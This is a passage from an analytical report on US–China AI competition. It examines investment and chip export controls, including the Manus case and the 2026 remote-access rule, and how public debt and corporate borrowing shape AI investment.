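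The industry's lobbying supports the profit explanation. Leading firms have told Washington that limits on exports and investment cut the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Companies that gain from talk of a race thus still treat sales, including sales to China, as the source of their money.

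Rivalry matters more for companies whose main customer is the government. Palantir's revenue from the US government rose 90% in a year, to $809 million in the second quarter of 2026, though that is only about 0.4% of what the big technology companies invest in a quarter. Investors may also accept lower returns from companies that they expect Washington to protect, which would lower those companies' cost of capital without any public spending. This effect could be large, but it would be hard to find in company accounts.

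The fourth step depends on how inputs combine. Suppose rivalry gave the United States 10% more computing power. AI progress would rise by about 2% if chips matter as little as Douglas and Verstyuk assume, and by the full 10% if chips are scarce and nothing can replace them. Both figures assume that more money buys more machines, but Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and memory, and in a shortage some of the extra money goes to higher prices.

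Rivalry has probably added a modest amount to American AI investment, more through permits and trade policy than through government funding. It probably matters more in China, because the state has more say in where money goes.

### Limits on investment across the border

For years American venture capital helped to fund Chinese technology start-ups. President Biden ordered restrictions on this investment in August 2023, and the rules took effect on 2 January 2025. Americans may not invest in Chinese AI companies whose systems serve military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, or were trained with a very large amount of compute. They must report certain other AI deals to the Treasury, and the rules don't restrict the rest. In the first 21 months the Treasury received only about 100 reports on AI and chips combined, according to the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security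 Program Regulations* (2026).

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury published draft rules that would make US limits on investment in Chinese AI much stricter. The rules, which carry out a law on outbound investment that Congress passed in December 2025, would drop the compute thresholds and ban covered investment in any company under Chinese control that develops an AI system of any kind. According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), a company that builds an agent on top of somebody else's model would count as a developer, and so would a maker of AI-controlled robots. The Treasury argues that no threshold can separate advanced models from ordinary ones any more. The law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

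The draft rules also respond to the case of Manus, an AI agent launched in March 2025 by Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in Beijing in 2022. Soon after the launch, the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at nearly $500 million. The Treasury then investigated Benchmark. According to a source in AFP's *Caught between great powers* (2026), that inquiry was the main reason the company moved all its operations to Singapore, rather than only a small team. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company, reportedly for $2 billion. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) points out that the Treasury had struggled to justify its inquiry once the company was in Singapore. The draft rules would look at where a company does most of its business and who directs it.

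Beijing objected for the opposite reason. On 27 April 2026 its investment reviewers prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it, although Meta had already taken control. Mondaq's *Manus案的监管逻辑与AI企业跨境资本运作的合规路径* (2026) calls this the first foreign purchase in AI that China has publicly stopped under its 2021 security rules. The reviewers disregarded Manus's Singapore address because its technology, data and team came from China. By 11 August Manus was preparing to operate as an independent company again.

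New Chinese rules have since made such a move much harder. Regulations on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, restrict the transfer of controlled technology through staff who go to work abroad, or through cross-border training and technical advice. A founder can therefore break export law without sending any files. Since 15 September the authorities have also been able to stop people from leaving if they suspect them of endangering China's industrial or technological security. Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission for even short trips, according to The Standard's *China expands overseas travel curbs for top AI talent*.

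These rules reduce funding partly by limiting how investors can later sell their stakes. A venture investor values a start-up by what somebody may later pay for it. If American companies can't buy the start-up and its founders can't move, investors can sell only through a share listing in Hong Kong or mainland China or to a Chinese company, so a foreign investor will offer less at the start. The size of the effect is uncertain. Chinese AI venture funding peaked in 2021, two years before the first American order, so something else began the decline. The American rules may have deepened it, but they produced only about 100 reports in 21 months, so they can't have stopped a large flow of investment.

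### How chip export controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need an export licence. In October 2022 it began to require one for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designs its chips in America but has them made in Taiwan, so the controls rely on a foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. The law still applies to a Taiwanese chip after a manufacturer in another country has built it into a server.

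BIS has had to revise its chip export controls repeatedly. At first, one of its tests was how fast chips exchange data with one another. In October 2023 it replaced that test with one for performance density, or computing power relative to the chip's size, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor that keeps it from spending much of its time waiting for data. The Biden administration's last attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, divided all countries into tiers, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

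All these rules covered shipments of chips, so they didn't apply to renting them. BIS had itself advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its controls. Chinese companies therefore used the same chips in other companies' data centres. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google, and that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

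A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying how many trillion operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip frontier cluster.

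Suppose a Malaysian operator legally imported 5,000 H100s in 2025 and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The rented chips add up to 16 million units, which is over the limit. BIS now treats the change in their use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. An operator that was already renting them out has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get the licence. BIS adds together chips split between two linked buildings. The rule also covers renting through a middleman, and depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. When the operator orders more chips, the supplier must ask who the operator's customers are. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation.

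The Malaysian operator has a second problem, because new chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report each month. In every country, an exception covers data centres that only run systems for recommending products or content, which helps social media companies but not chatbot developers.

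Two things could weaken the rule. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it could still approve many of them. It may also lack the power to regulate a service. BIS earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, which implies it thought it needed one, and Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale considers the legal basis unclear.

### Starving Chinese developers or feeding Chinese chipmakers

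If the new rule worked perfectly and the Institute for Progress is right about rented compute, China would lose about a quarter of its AI computing power. Its AI progress would slow by between 6% and 25%, depending on how well researchers can substitute for chips. In practice the loss would be smaller, because some operators will get licences and others will cheat. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Singh, who reports the claim, does not say whether the companies rented or smuggled the chips.

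Critics say, with good reason, that the controls create a protected market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers now have more reason to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. According to JPMorganChase, DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips, though this is hard to reconcile with DePue's claim.

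The same purchase can set back a Chinese AI developer and help fund a Chinese chipmaker. Suppose a developer spends $300 million a year on rented Nvidia chips and has to switch to Chinese chips that cost three times as much for the same computing power, the middle of Goldman Sachs's range. With the same budget, it gets a third of the computing power and falls behind this year. The whole $300 million now goes to Chinese suppliers, which gives the chipmaker more to invest for later years.

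How much US export controls eventually help Chinese chipmakers depends on whether those firms lack customers or factories. They seem to lack factories, since Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's while Chinese developers say they need far more chips than they can get. More orders won't fix that quickly. The controls also cover chipmaking machines and the memory used with the chips, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad by narrowing the ways a foreign factory can show that a chip isn't meant for AI. For the next two or three years, the controls probably hold Chinese developers back more than they help Chinese chipmakers replace Nvidia. Over ten years the balance could reverse if the money redirected to Chinese suppliers pays for working Chinese chipmaking equipment.

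### Separating rivalry from profit

Total spending can't show whether US–China rivalry or profit motivates AI investment, because spending has risen along with both the rivalry and the demand for AI. The timing of budget increases would help distinguish the two motives. Rivalry is the better explanation if companies raise their budgets after export controls or a surprising Chinese model without changing their sales forecasts, and profit is the better explanation if budgets follow customer orders. But a strong Chinese model is also a commercial threat, so an American company might respond to DeepSeek just as it would to Google.

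Comparisons between companies would be more convincing. The Treasury's draft rules extend the investment ban to much of biotechnology, which the old rules did not cover. If the final rules keep this change, researchers could compare funding for Chinese biotech start-ups before and after March 2027 with funding for start-ups in fields the rules don't cover. To test whether the export controls help Chinese chipmakers grow, they could compare the growth of companies that make AI chips with that of companies that make simple chips that anyone may sell to China.

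Decisions by the new Congress may show whether public spending on the rivalry affects American technology companies' AI investment. If Congress cuts funding for defence AI and the large companies keep their budgets unchanged, that spending had little effect on those budgets. Only a longer fall in AI revenue would show whether fear of China could sustain the investment without profit.

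## How public debt can weaken or support AI investment

How much either government can put into AI depends partly on what it already owes. Public debt is everything a government owes, though China's total varies with which local debts are included. A government runs a deficit when it spends more than it collects in a year, and the deficit adds to its debt. Net interest is the interest a government pays minus the interest it receives, and the primary deficit is the deficit without net interest. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, put US net interest at $1 trillion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to IBTimes UK's *'Trust Doesn't Collapse Overnight'* (2026).

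### How debt grows

Next year's debt equals this year's debt plus interest plus the primary deficit. Dividing everything by next year's GDP gives

d(next) = d × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + p

where d is debt, r is the average interest rate on it, g is the growth rate of GDP, and p is next year's primary deficit. Debt and the primary deficit are both shares of GDP. Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate 3.5%, growth 4% and the primary deficit 3%. Old debt shrinks slightly relative to the economy, to 99.5% (100 × 1.035 / 1.04), because growth is faster than interest. The primary deficit then lifts the total to 102.5%.

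The gap between the interest rate (r) and the growth rate (g) matters as much as the size of the debt. If the interest rate in this example were 5%, debt would reach 104% of GDP. At 3.5%, the government could run a primary deficit of just under 0.5% of GDP indefinitely without its debt ratio rising. Economists have four main reasons to think that a growing debt ratio weakens a country's AI effort: interest payments take money from research budgets, government borrowing makes private borrowing more expensive, investors in innovative firms fear future taxes, and a government deep in debt can do less in an emergency.

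### Interest payments and research budgets

Money paid to bondholders can't fund research grants or government orders for AI systems. Hoover Institution researchers make this argument about defence, infrastructure and research. Third Way's *What to know about Interest Spending and Crowd Out* (2025) describes interest as the fastest-growing part of the federal budget. Neither source tests how much research spending falls when interest payments rise. A government can also respond to higher interest payments by raising taxes or borrowing more. Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argues in The Korea Times' *America's looming debt reckoning* that Washington has mostly chosen to borrow.

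The closest evidence concerns recessions. Pellens, Peters and colleagues (2018) studied public research spending in 26 mostly rich countries from 1995 to 2015 and found that on average it rose in good times and fell in bad ones, with large differences between countries. So governments do cut research when money is short, but interest costs grow over years, which leaves more time to choose other cuts than the sudden loss of revenue in a recession.

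If public debt led the US government to cut its AI spending, frontier AI in the United States would lose little directly. By Stanford HAI's count, federal AI contracts and grants averaged $1.7 billion a year, so halving them would remove a sum equal to about 0.1% of what the large technology companies are spending in 2026. Cuts to university research would do more damage, though slowly, because universities train the people AI companies hire. China has more to lose from government cuts because state money makes up a larger share of its AI funding.

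### The cost of borrowing for private firms

Crowding out occurs when government borrowing reduces private investment by raising interest rates or absorbing credit. Lenders can always buy government bonds, so a company has to offer them a higher rate than the government does. When the government's rate rises, the company's usually does too.

The effect of debt on interest rates is hard to measure because governments borrow most in recessions, when central banks cut rates. A simple comparison would make debt appear to lower rates. Economists therefore usually compare forecasts of debt several years ahead with the interest rates investors expect several years ahead. But debt has risen for decades, and two series with long trends can seem related by accident. To avoid this, Plante, Richter and Zubairy, in *Interest Rate Effects of Federal Debt*, compared changes in the two series instead of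 their levels. Using American data from 1976 to 2025, they found that a one-percentage-point rise in the ratio of debt to GDP raises the five-year interest rate expected five years ahead by about 0.03 percentage points. *Revisiting the Interest Rate Effects of Federal Debt*, another version of the study, attributes about three-quarters of the increase to the term premium, the extra yield investors ask for holding long bonds instead of a series of short ones.

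Other estimates are close. The CBO uses 2 basis points, as Schafer (2024) explains in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Debt and Long-Term Interest Rates*. The Mercatus Center's *Why Are Interest Rates So High?* argues that this is too low and that most studies find 3 to 5.

The CBO forecasts that American debt will rise from 101% to 120% of GDP by 2036. At the estimated 3 basis points per percentage point of debt to GDP, that would raise long-term interest rates by about 0.6 percentage points. The increase matters more for assets that last longer. If a company borrows $4 billion at 5% to buy an AI cluster that wears out in five years, the cluster loses $800 million in value each year and the company pays $200 million in interest. Another 0.6 points adds $24 million, or 2.4%, to that annual cost. A $4 billion power plant that lasts 40 years loses only $100 million a year, so the same $24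 million raises its annual cost by 8%. Public debt therefore probably does more harm to the electricity supply that AI needs than to purchases of chips.

The CBO also estimates that each extra dollar of federal borrowing reduces private investment by 33 cents, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. Extra saving and foreign lenders supply the other 67 cents. The reduction affects private investment of every kind, and projects that barely cover their costs are likely to be cancelled first. AI companies expect very high returns, so their investment probably falls less than that of housebuilders or ordinary manufacturers.

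The higher interest rates that crowd out private investment also add to the government's debt. In the worked example, growth exceeds the interest rate by half a point. If each additional point of debt raises the interest rate by 3 basis points, about 17 more points would close that gap, which would take about seven years at 2.5 points a year. The actual change would be slower, because the government pays the new rate only on newly issued bonds, including those that replace old ones.

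### What investors ask of innovative firms

Public debt may also affect innovative firms more than others. The best-known study of this is *Government Debt and the Returns to Innovation* by Croce, Nguyen and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2019. The figures below are from the 2016 working paper. The study concerns the cost of equity, which is the return shareholders expect for investing in a company. When they expect a higher return, they pay less for its shares, and the company must give up more ownership for each dollar it raises.

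Croce and colleagues studied the share returns and accounts of listed American companies from 1966 to 2013. Each year they ranked the companies by research spending as a share of total assets and divided them into ten groups of about equal market value. The top group returned about 6 percentage points a year more than the bottom group, with a standard error of 3 points. The researchers attribute roughly a third of this difference to the top group's greater exposure to changes in public debt and spending.

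The premium was also larger after periods of high debt. The link is weak over one or two quarters but strong over five years, when debt and two standard predictors of share returns (the market's price relative to its dividends, and its volatility) together account for 42% of the variation in the premium. Across the economy from 1947 to 2013, a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of the debt ratio was followed by a fall of 0.24 standard deviations in the growth of research spending, while investment in buildings and machines hardly changed. Research-heavy companies cut both kinds of spending, but cut research more. By these estimates, a debt ratio 10 points higher is associated with output about 1% lower after five years.

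To explain the pattern, Croce and colleagues built a mathematical model of an economy that grows through invention. Companies pay for research to obtain patents, and a patent is worth the after-tax profits that investors expect from it. The government funds its spending by borrowing or taxing profits. When debt is high, an unexpected change in the budget leads to a larger change in future taxes, so companies are less certain how much profit they will keep. This uncertainty reduces the value of patents more than that of factories, because patents depend entirely on future monopoly profits, which fluctuate widely. Investors therefore demand a higher return from innovative companies and shift money towards physical capital.

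Average debt is 60% of GDP in one version of this model economy and 30% in the other. In the low-debt version, the extra return investors require from innovative companies is 0.65 percentage points a year lower, and the economy grows about 0.2 points a year faster. The average tax rate is about 35% in both, so the difference comes from uncertainty about taxes, not their level. For example, an invention that earns $100 a year forever, or $65 after tax, is worth $650 to investors who want a 10% return and $610 to investors who want 10.65%. A company that has to spend $630 on the research would go ahead in the first case but not in the second.

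The model matches the data only roughly. It predicts an effect of debt on growth over five years that is nearly three times the measured one, and an effect on the premium that is a little over half the measured one. The measurements are also less certain than one would expect from 191 quarters of data, because the strongest results concern five-year periods, and the sample contains fewer than ten that don't overlap. American debt moved in a few long waves over that time, so anything else that changed slowly could have produced the same pattern.

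The result also may not apply to today's AI companies. In the top group, research spending averaged 77% of total assets, which is typical of small companies with few buildings or machines. The study gave every company equal weight, so large companies counted no more than small ones. The hyperscalers own enormous amounts of physical capital, and in the model money moves into physical capital when debt rises. OpenAI is a better match, but it isn't listed, so studies of share prices leave it out. A loss-making developer pays no tax on profits yet, but nearly all its value lies in future profits, so in theory it should be especially vulnerable to fear of future taxes.

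Federal debt of about 100% of GDP, far above the average in the study, did not stop American AI companies from raising record sums in 2025 and 2026. It may have increased their financing costs, but nobody has measured this effect for AI.

### Room to act in an emergency

Governments borrow to fight wars and to get through recessions and pandemics. R Street Institute's *Debt and National Security Part 1* argues that when they borrow at emergency levels in ordinary years, they have less room to borrow when a threat appears. Rogoff thinks the United States is nowhere near a debt crisis, but that even a serious scare would limit its response to a recession or financial crisis. He also thinks the country's current course leaves no room for a war, an environmental catastrophe or a large cyberattack.

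The danger for AI is a sudden fall in investment. If companies that borrowed to build data centres could not repay, a government might want to rescue them or their lenders, or buy computing power that would otherwise stand idle. A rescue costing 5% of American GDP, about $1.5 trillion, would raise long-term interest rates by only 0.15 percentage points if each percentage point added to the debt-to-GDP ratio raised them by 0.03. But that estimate comes from decades in which investors treated American bonds as a safe place to keep money during a crisis. It is a poor guide to what would happen if they stopped doing so, which is also when a rescue would be most expensive.

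### Borrowing that adds to capacity

Borrowing can also strengthen a country's AI effort if the money pays for things that private firms need but would underfund, such as basic research and power lines. In *Can government R&D expenditure promote innovation?* (2024), Ding, Yin and colleagues found that government research spending raised the capacity to innovate in 37 mostly rich countries from 2000 to 2021. *Enhancing Private Sector R&D Investment in OECD Countries* (2025) finds that government support increased companies' own research spending, instead of replacing it, in 33 such countries from 2005 to 2019. Neither study examines AI or whether the governments had borrowed the money.

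According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower deficits, CBO research also finds that the effect of debt on interest rates depends on which policy causes the debt. Borrowing for a tax cut, for example, may affect rates differently from borrowing the same amount for a new power grid.

Few public investments raise enough tax revenue to cover the interest on the money borrowed for them. If Washington borrows $100 billion at 3.5%, it owes $3.5 billion in interest each year. Federal revenue is about 17% of GDP, so the project has to raise annual output by about $21 billion before the extra tax covers the interest. That is a 21% annual return, which some research may reach but most power lines won't. This test is too strict when the economy grows faster than the interest rate, because the debt then shrinks relative to GDP even if the government borrows to pay the interest.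 Power lines that return less than 21% can still be worth building for the data centres they supply.

A government that borrows in its own currency has more room to borrow because its central bank can always create the money to repay, so it risks inflation rather than forced default. The United States has a further advantage because other countries hold dollars as reserves. However, inflation reduces the real value of a debt only until investors demand higher rates on new bonds, and a government with short-term debt has to issue new bonds sooner. American federal debt has an average remaining life of about six years, whereas more than 40% of Britain's debt a century ago had no repayment date.

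### Interest and military spending

The historian Niall Ferguson (2025) proposes in *Ferguson's Law* that any great power that spends more on debt service than on defence risks ceasing to be one. He named the law after the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson, who warned against governments that treat borrowing as unlimited. The United States crossed this threshold in 2024, when net interest was 3.1% of GDP and defence spending was 3.0%.

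Ferguson's cases include several empires that borrowed heavily and then declined. In Castile, the core of the Spanish empire, interest on long-term bonds rose from 52% of revenue in 1667 to 87% in 1687. In 1780 the French monarchy spent 43% of its budget on debt and about 25% on its war department, and the French Revolution began nine years later. The Ottoman Empire spent 2.7 times as much on debt service as on its military in 1875, the year it defaulted.

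But Britain spent more on debt than on its army and navy for most of the eighteenth century, according to one of the two sets of figures Ferguson uses, and it went on to defeat France. It could borrow at rates about 2.4 percentage points lower than France could. Britain again spent more on debt than on its military from 1920 to 1936. In 1933, interest took 5.5% of GDP and the military 2.4%. Ferguson links this to the Treasury's resistance to rearming against Germany, and considers it the closest parallel to the United States today. Yet military spending overtook debt spending again in 1937, and Britain won the war. In 1913, all the great powers spent more on their militaries than on debt, and they went to war with one another the next year.

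These cases fit a weaker claim, that heavy interest costs leave less money for defence. They can't show that the point where interest overtakes defence spending is special, because Ferguson chose countries with large debts and did not compare them with a full list of great powers. His general definition of debt service also includes repayments of principal, but his American comparison counts only interest. With principal included, US debt service would have overtaken defence spending long before 2024, because the United States replaces trillions of dollars of maturing bonds every year.

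The economist Dean Baker mocks Ferguson's rule in *Elite Historian Niall Ferguson Wants to Bring Back Tax Farming*. He points out that Washington could satisfy it by spending another $100 billion a year on the military, or by relabelling roads and medical research as defence. He also argued that investors were not worried, because the ten-year interest rate, then about 4.2%, was lower than in the late 1990s, when the budget was in surplus. That argument is weaker now that borrowing costs have risen. Another economist, Steve Keen, quoted in Tax Research UK's *Steve Keen wrote this on Substack yesterday*, objects that Ferguson ignores how governments create money. That is a good reply to fears of forced default, but it doesn't remove the risk of inflation.

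Ferguson's rule applies less directly to AI than to armies, because private companies fund most American frontier AI. The stronger connection is AI's possible effect on the debt. Ferguson writes that without deep cuts to pensions and health care, only a "productivity miracle" could bring the United States back within the limit, and he names AI as the candidate. Pringle (2026) reports in *When interest on national debt overtook military spending, it triggered a limit* that Wall Street is betting on the same thing.

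With debt at 100% of GDP, an interest rate of 3.5% and a primary deficit of 3%, GDP would have to grow by 6.7% a year, including inflation, just to keep the debt ratio from rising. The actual growth needed is lower because faster growth would also raise tax revenue and reduce the primary deficit. But interest rates tend to rise with growth, and Rogoff expects the extra tax revenue from AI to be disappointing.

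### Japan, France and the Gulf

Japan's government has supported chips and AI despite owing more than twice the country's annual GDP. In late 2024 it announced at least 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public support for the two industries by 2030, and it has subsidised factories for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Japanese start-up Rapidus. Japan's debt is about 100 percentage points of GDP higher than America's. If the American estimate of 3 basis points per percentage point of debt applied to Japan, its interest rates would be about 3 percentage points higher than America's. They have been lower for decades, partly because Japanese savers and the central bank hold most of the bonds. The estimate therefore can't be assumed to hold in other countries. Japan's interest rates have risen since 2024, so the same debt may restrict its government more in future.

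France's public debt exceeds its annual GDP, and it can't create euros on its own, though Rogoff notes that it can fall back on a stronger Germany. At a Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment, nearly all of it from private and foreign investors, including a data-centre project backed by the United Arab Emirates. A government short of money might well choose this approach, but so might one with little debt that preferred to leave AI to companies. Foreign investors raise their money outside France, so French public borrowing barely affects their financing costs. They still have reason to fear future French taxes, and because the €109 billion consists of pledges, that fear could reduce what they spend.

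Strong public finances have not been enough to put the Gulf states ahead of the United States and China in AI. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia own sovereign funds worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and have set up their own AI companies and investment funds. But they depend on American chips and export licences, and have few researchers of their own. Much of their money goes abroad. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among the first backers of Stargate, so some of the Gulf's wealth pays for data centres in the United States.

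## US federal debt and the borrowing for data centres

The US government and the companies that build data centres now borrow from many of the same investors. In 2026 the government ran the third-largest deficit in its history, American companies sold bonds at a record pace, and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds reached its highest level since 2002. This makes the year a useful test of whether public debt and AI investment hinder each other, although a war and rising oil prices were pushing up interest rates at the same time.

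### The federal accounts in 2026

Federal debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026, after growing by $3 trillion in a year, according to Basu's *America's capital crunch* (2026). The government owes about $8 trillion of this to its own accounts, such as the Social Security trust fund. Investors and other outside holders own the remaining $32 trillion, which economists usually use to calculate the debt ratio. That is 100% of GDP, the highest share since 1946, according to IBTimes UK's *US Debt Surges 105% in a Decade to $40.2T* (2026). The government paid about 1.5% to 2% interest on its wartime borrowing, according to the economist Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *America is heading for a debtpocalypse*, but it now pays 3.53% on average.

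In the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, the US federal deficit was $1.99 trillion, or 6.2% of GDP, compared with a 50-year average of 3.8%. Some of that won't recur, because it came from $145 billion that the Treasury refunded after the Supreme Court struck down many of the president's tariffs (WAM, *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion*, 2026). Without the refunds, the deficit would still have been nearly 6% of GDP in a year when the economy grew.

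*U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (Ma, 2026) reports that net interest on the federal debt came to $1.05 trillion, up 8% in a year. That is 3.2% of GDP, above the previous record, set in 1991. The press also reports two larger figures. The gross figure of $1.36 trillion includes interest that the Treasury pays to the government's own trust funds. The CBO's figure of $1.14 trillion leaves out those payments but doesn't subtract what the government earns on its own lending.

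The US government spends more on interest than on defence. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) recorded $931 billion of net interest and $804 billion of defence spending in the first ten months of the fiscal year. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects $2.1 trillion of interest and $1.1 trillion of defence spending in 2036 if current laws stay in place. The president wants a $1.5 trillion Pentagon budget, which would put defence ahead again but add to the debt unless Congress raised taxes or cut other programmes.

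The federal deficit was $404 billion in October 2026, the first month of the fiscal year and a record for any October, according to Cyprus Mail's *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (2026). Pringle (2026), in *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*, put the borrowing at more than $100 billion a week, but the government paid some November benefits early. Adjusted for those payments, the deficit was $285 billion, or about $64 billion a week, still 49% more than a year earlier.

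### Refinancing the debt and paying for research

Higher interest rates raise federal interest costs mainly as old debt comes due. Basu puts the amount due in fiscal 2026 at $9.7 trillion. If the Treasury replaces all of it at a rate one percentage point higher, it pays an extra $97 billion a year in interest.

This is a measure of sensitivity, not a forecast. Much of the maturing debt consists of Treasury bills, which last a year or less and already carry recent rates. Interest costs rise more when the Treasury replaces bonds it sold at very low rates in 2020 and 2021. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been issuing more short-term debt and retiring long-term bonds, so by October more than $10 trillion was due within twelve months. This policy probably keeps long-term yields a little lower and makes it easier for companies to sell long bonds. It also makes the government's interest costs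 increase faster when rates rise.

The CBO forecast an average ten-year Treasury yield of 4.1% for 2026, but the yield was 5.21% in mid-October. If yields stay about one point above the forecast, interest will reach $2.8 trillion by the end of the ten-year projection, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits.

The federal government spends far less than these sums on AI research. The extra $97 billion would pay for 57 years of federal AI contracts and grants at the average of $1.7 billion a year in Stanford HAI's count. By a wider count, civilian AI research budgets are roughly $3 billion a year in the middle of the decade, still less than a thirtieth of the $97 billion. The whole annual budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, equals about three days of net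 interest.

Rising interest payments have not yet displaced federal research funding. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 57%, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, and the agency cancelled more than a thousand existing grants. Congress rejected most of the cut and gave the NSF about $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026. The debt probably doesn't explain the proposal, because in the same year the administration backed a tax law that the CBO expects to raise the debt ratio. The cancelled grants have still disrupted university research, and restoring the budget doesn't bring back the students and staff who left.

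The pressure is more likely to build slowly. Congress votes on research money every year, but Social Security, Medicare and interest payments continue without a vote. The CBO expects the spending that Congress votes on annually to be 5.9% of GDP in 2026 and a lower share in each later year (*Answers to Questions for the Record*, 2026). Net interest rises from 3.2% to 4.6% of GDP over the same period. Congress also has to agree on funding by 11 December 2026 (Rainey, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*, 2026).

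### How AI companies moved from cash to debt

Large technology companies used to borrow little. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had historically carried less debt relative to their assets than other American firms. The five companies paid for investment out of their profits until capital expenditure began to use up nearly all their cash.

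Aldasoro and colleagues say the companies mostly avoided selling new shares because AI share prices are volatile, good moments to sell are short, and new shares dilute the existing owners. Debt spreads the cost over the years in which a data centre earns money. In early 2026 Wall Street expected AI-related companies to sell about $300 billion of investment-grade bonds that year, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. By August the hyperscalers' bond sales were on course to roughly double in 2026, and Goldman Sachs expected debt to fund more than a third of their AI spending by 2027, according to Basu.

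Some projects don't suit the bond market, because a half-built data centre may lack a power connection or depend on a single tenant. Many of these projects borrow from private credit funds, which negotiate loans directly with borrowers and usually hold them until the borrowers repay. Aldasoro and colleagues found that outstanding private credit to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, or nearly 8% of all private credit. They expect lending to these companies to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

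In the sample studied by Aldasoro and colleagues, AI-related borrowers paid about the same for loans as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate compared with 6.1. Lenders therefore seem to consider AI companies an ordinary risk, while shareholders expect exceptionally high profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the profits. Both groups could be right, since lenders need only enough revenue to cover the loan, while shareholders receive what is left. The sample also includes big-data and cloud-software firms, so its average loan of $169 million is a poor guide to borrowing for a data centre that costs billions.

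The average loan lasts 4.7 years. Chips last five to six years by the companies' own accounting, and buildings last much longer, so some of these borrowers, like the Treasury, will have to refinance at the prevailing market rate.

Part of the borrowing doesn't appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. Typically a separate company borrows to build a data centre, and a technology company signs a long lease. Basu cites a Wall Street Journal count of $3 trillion in future commitments by nine large technology companies, mostly for AI. Although the commitments aren't loans, the companies have to honour them even if demand is lower than expected.

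The AI investment boom is still fairly small by historical standards. Aldasoro and colleagues put American investment in data centres and chip factories at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025, half the size of the 1990s rise in technology investment. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s was more than five times as large as the current boom, relative to GDP.

### How data-centre debt reaches the Treasury market

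AI borrowing affects long-term interest rates through the risk it passes to investors, which depends on the length of the bonds as well as the amount borrowed. If interest rates rise from 5% to 6%, a ten-year bond that pays 5% loses about 7% of its price, and a thirty-year bond about 14%. Investors call this sensitivity duration, and they ask for higher yields when they have to hold more of it. Traders compare bonds of different lengths by converting them into ten-year equivalents, so $1 billion of thirty-year bonds counts as nearly $2 billion of ten-year bonds.

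In *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in February 2026, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls applied the measure to AI. They describe three channels, the simplest of which is the sale of long-term bonds. The $300 billion of sales that Wall Street expected for 2026 would add up to $360 billion in ten-year equivalents, or about an eighth of the interest-rate risk that Treasury issuance adds. This implies that Treasury issuance adds about $2.9 trillion in ten-year equivalents.

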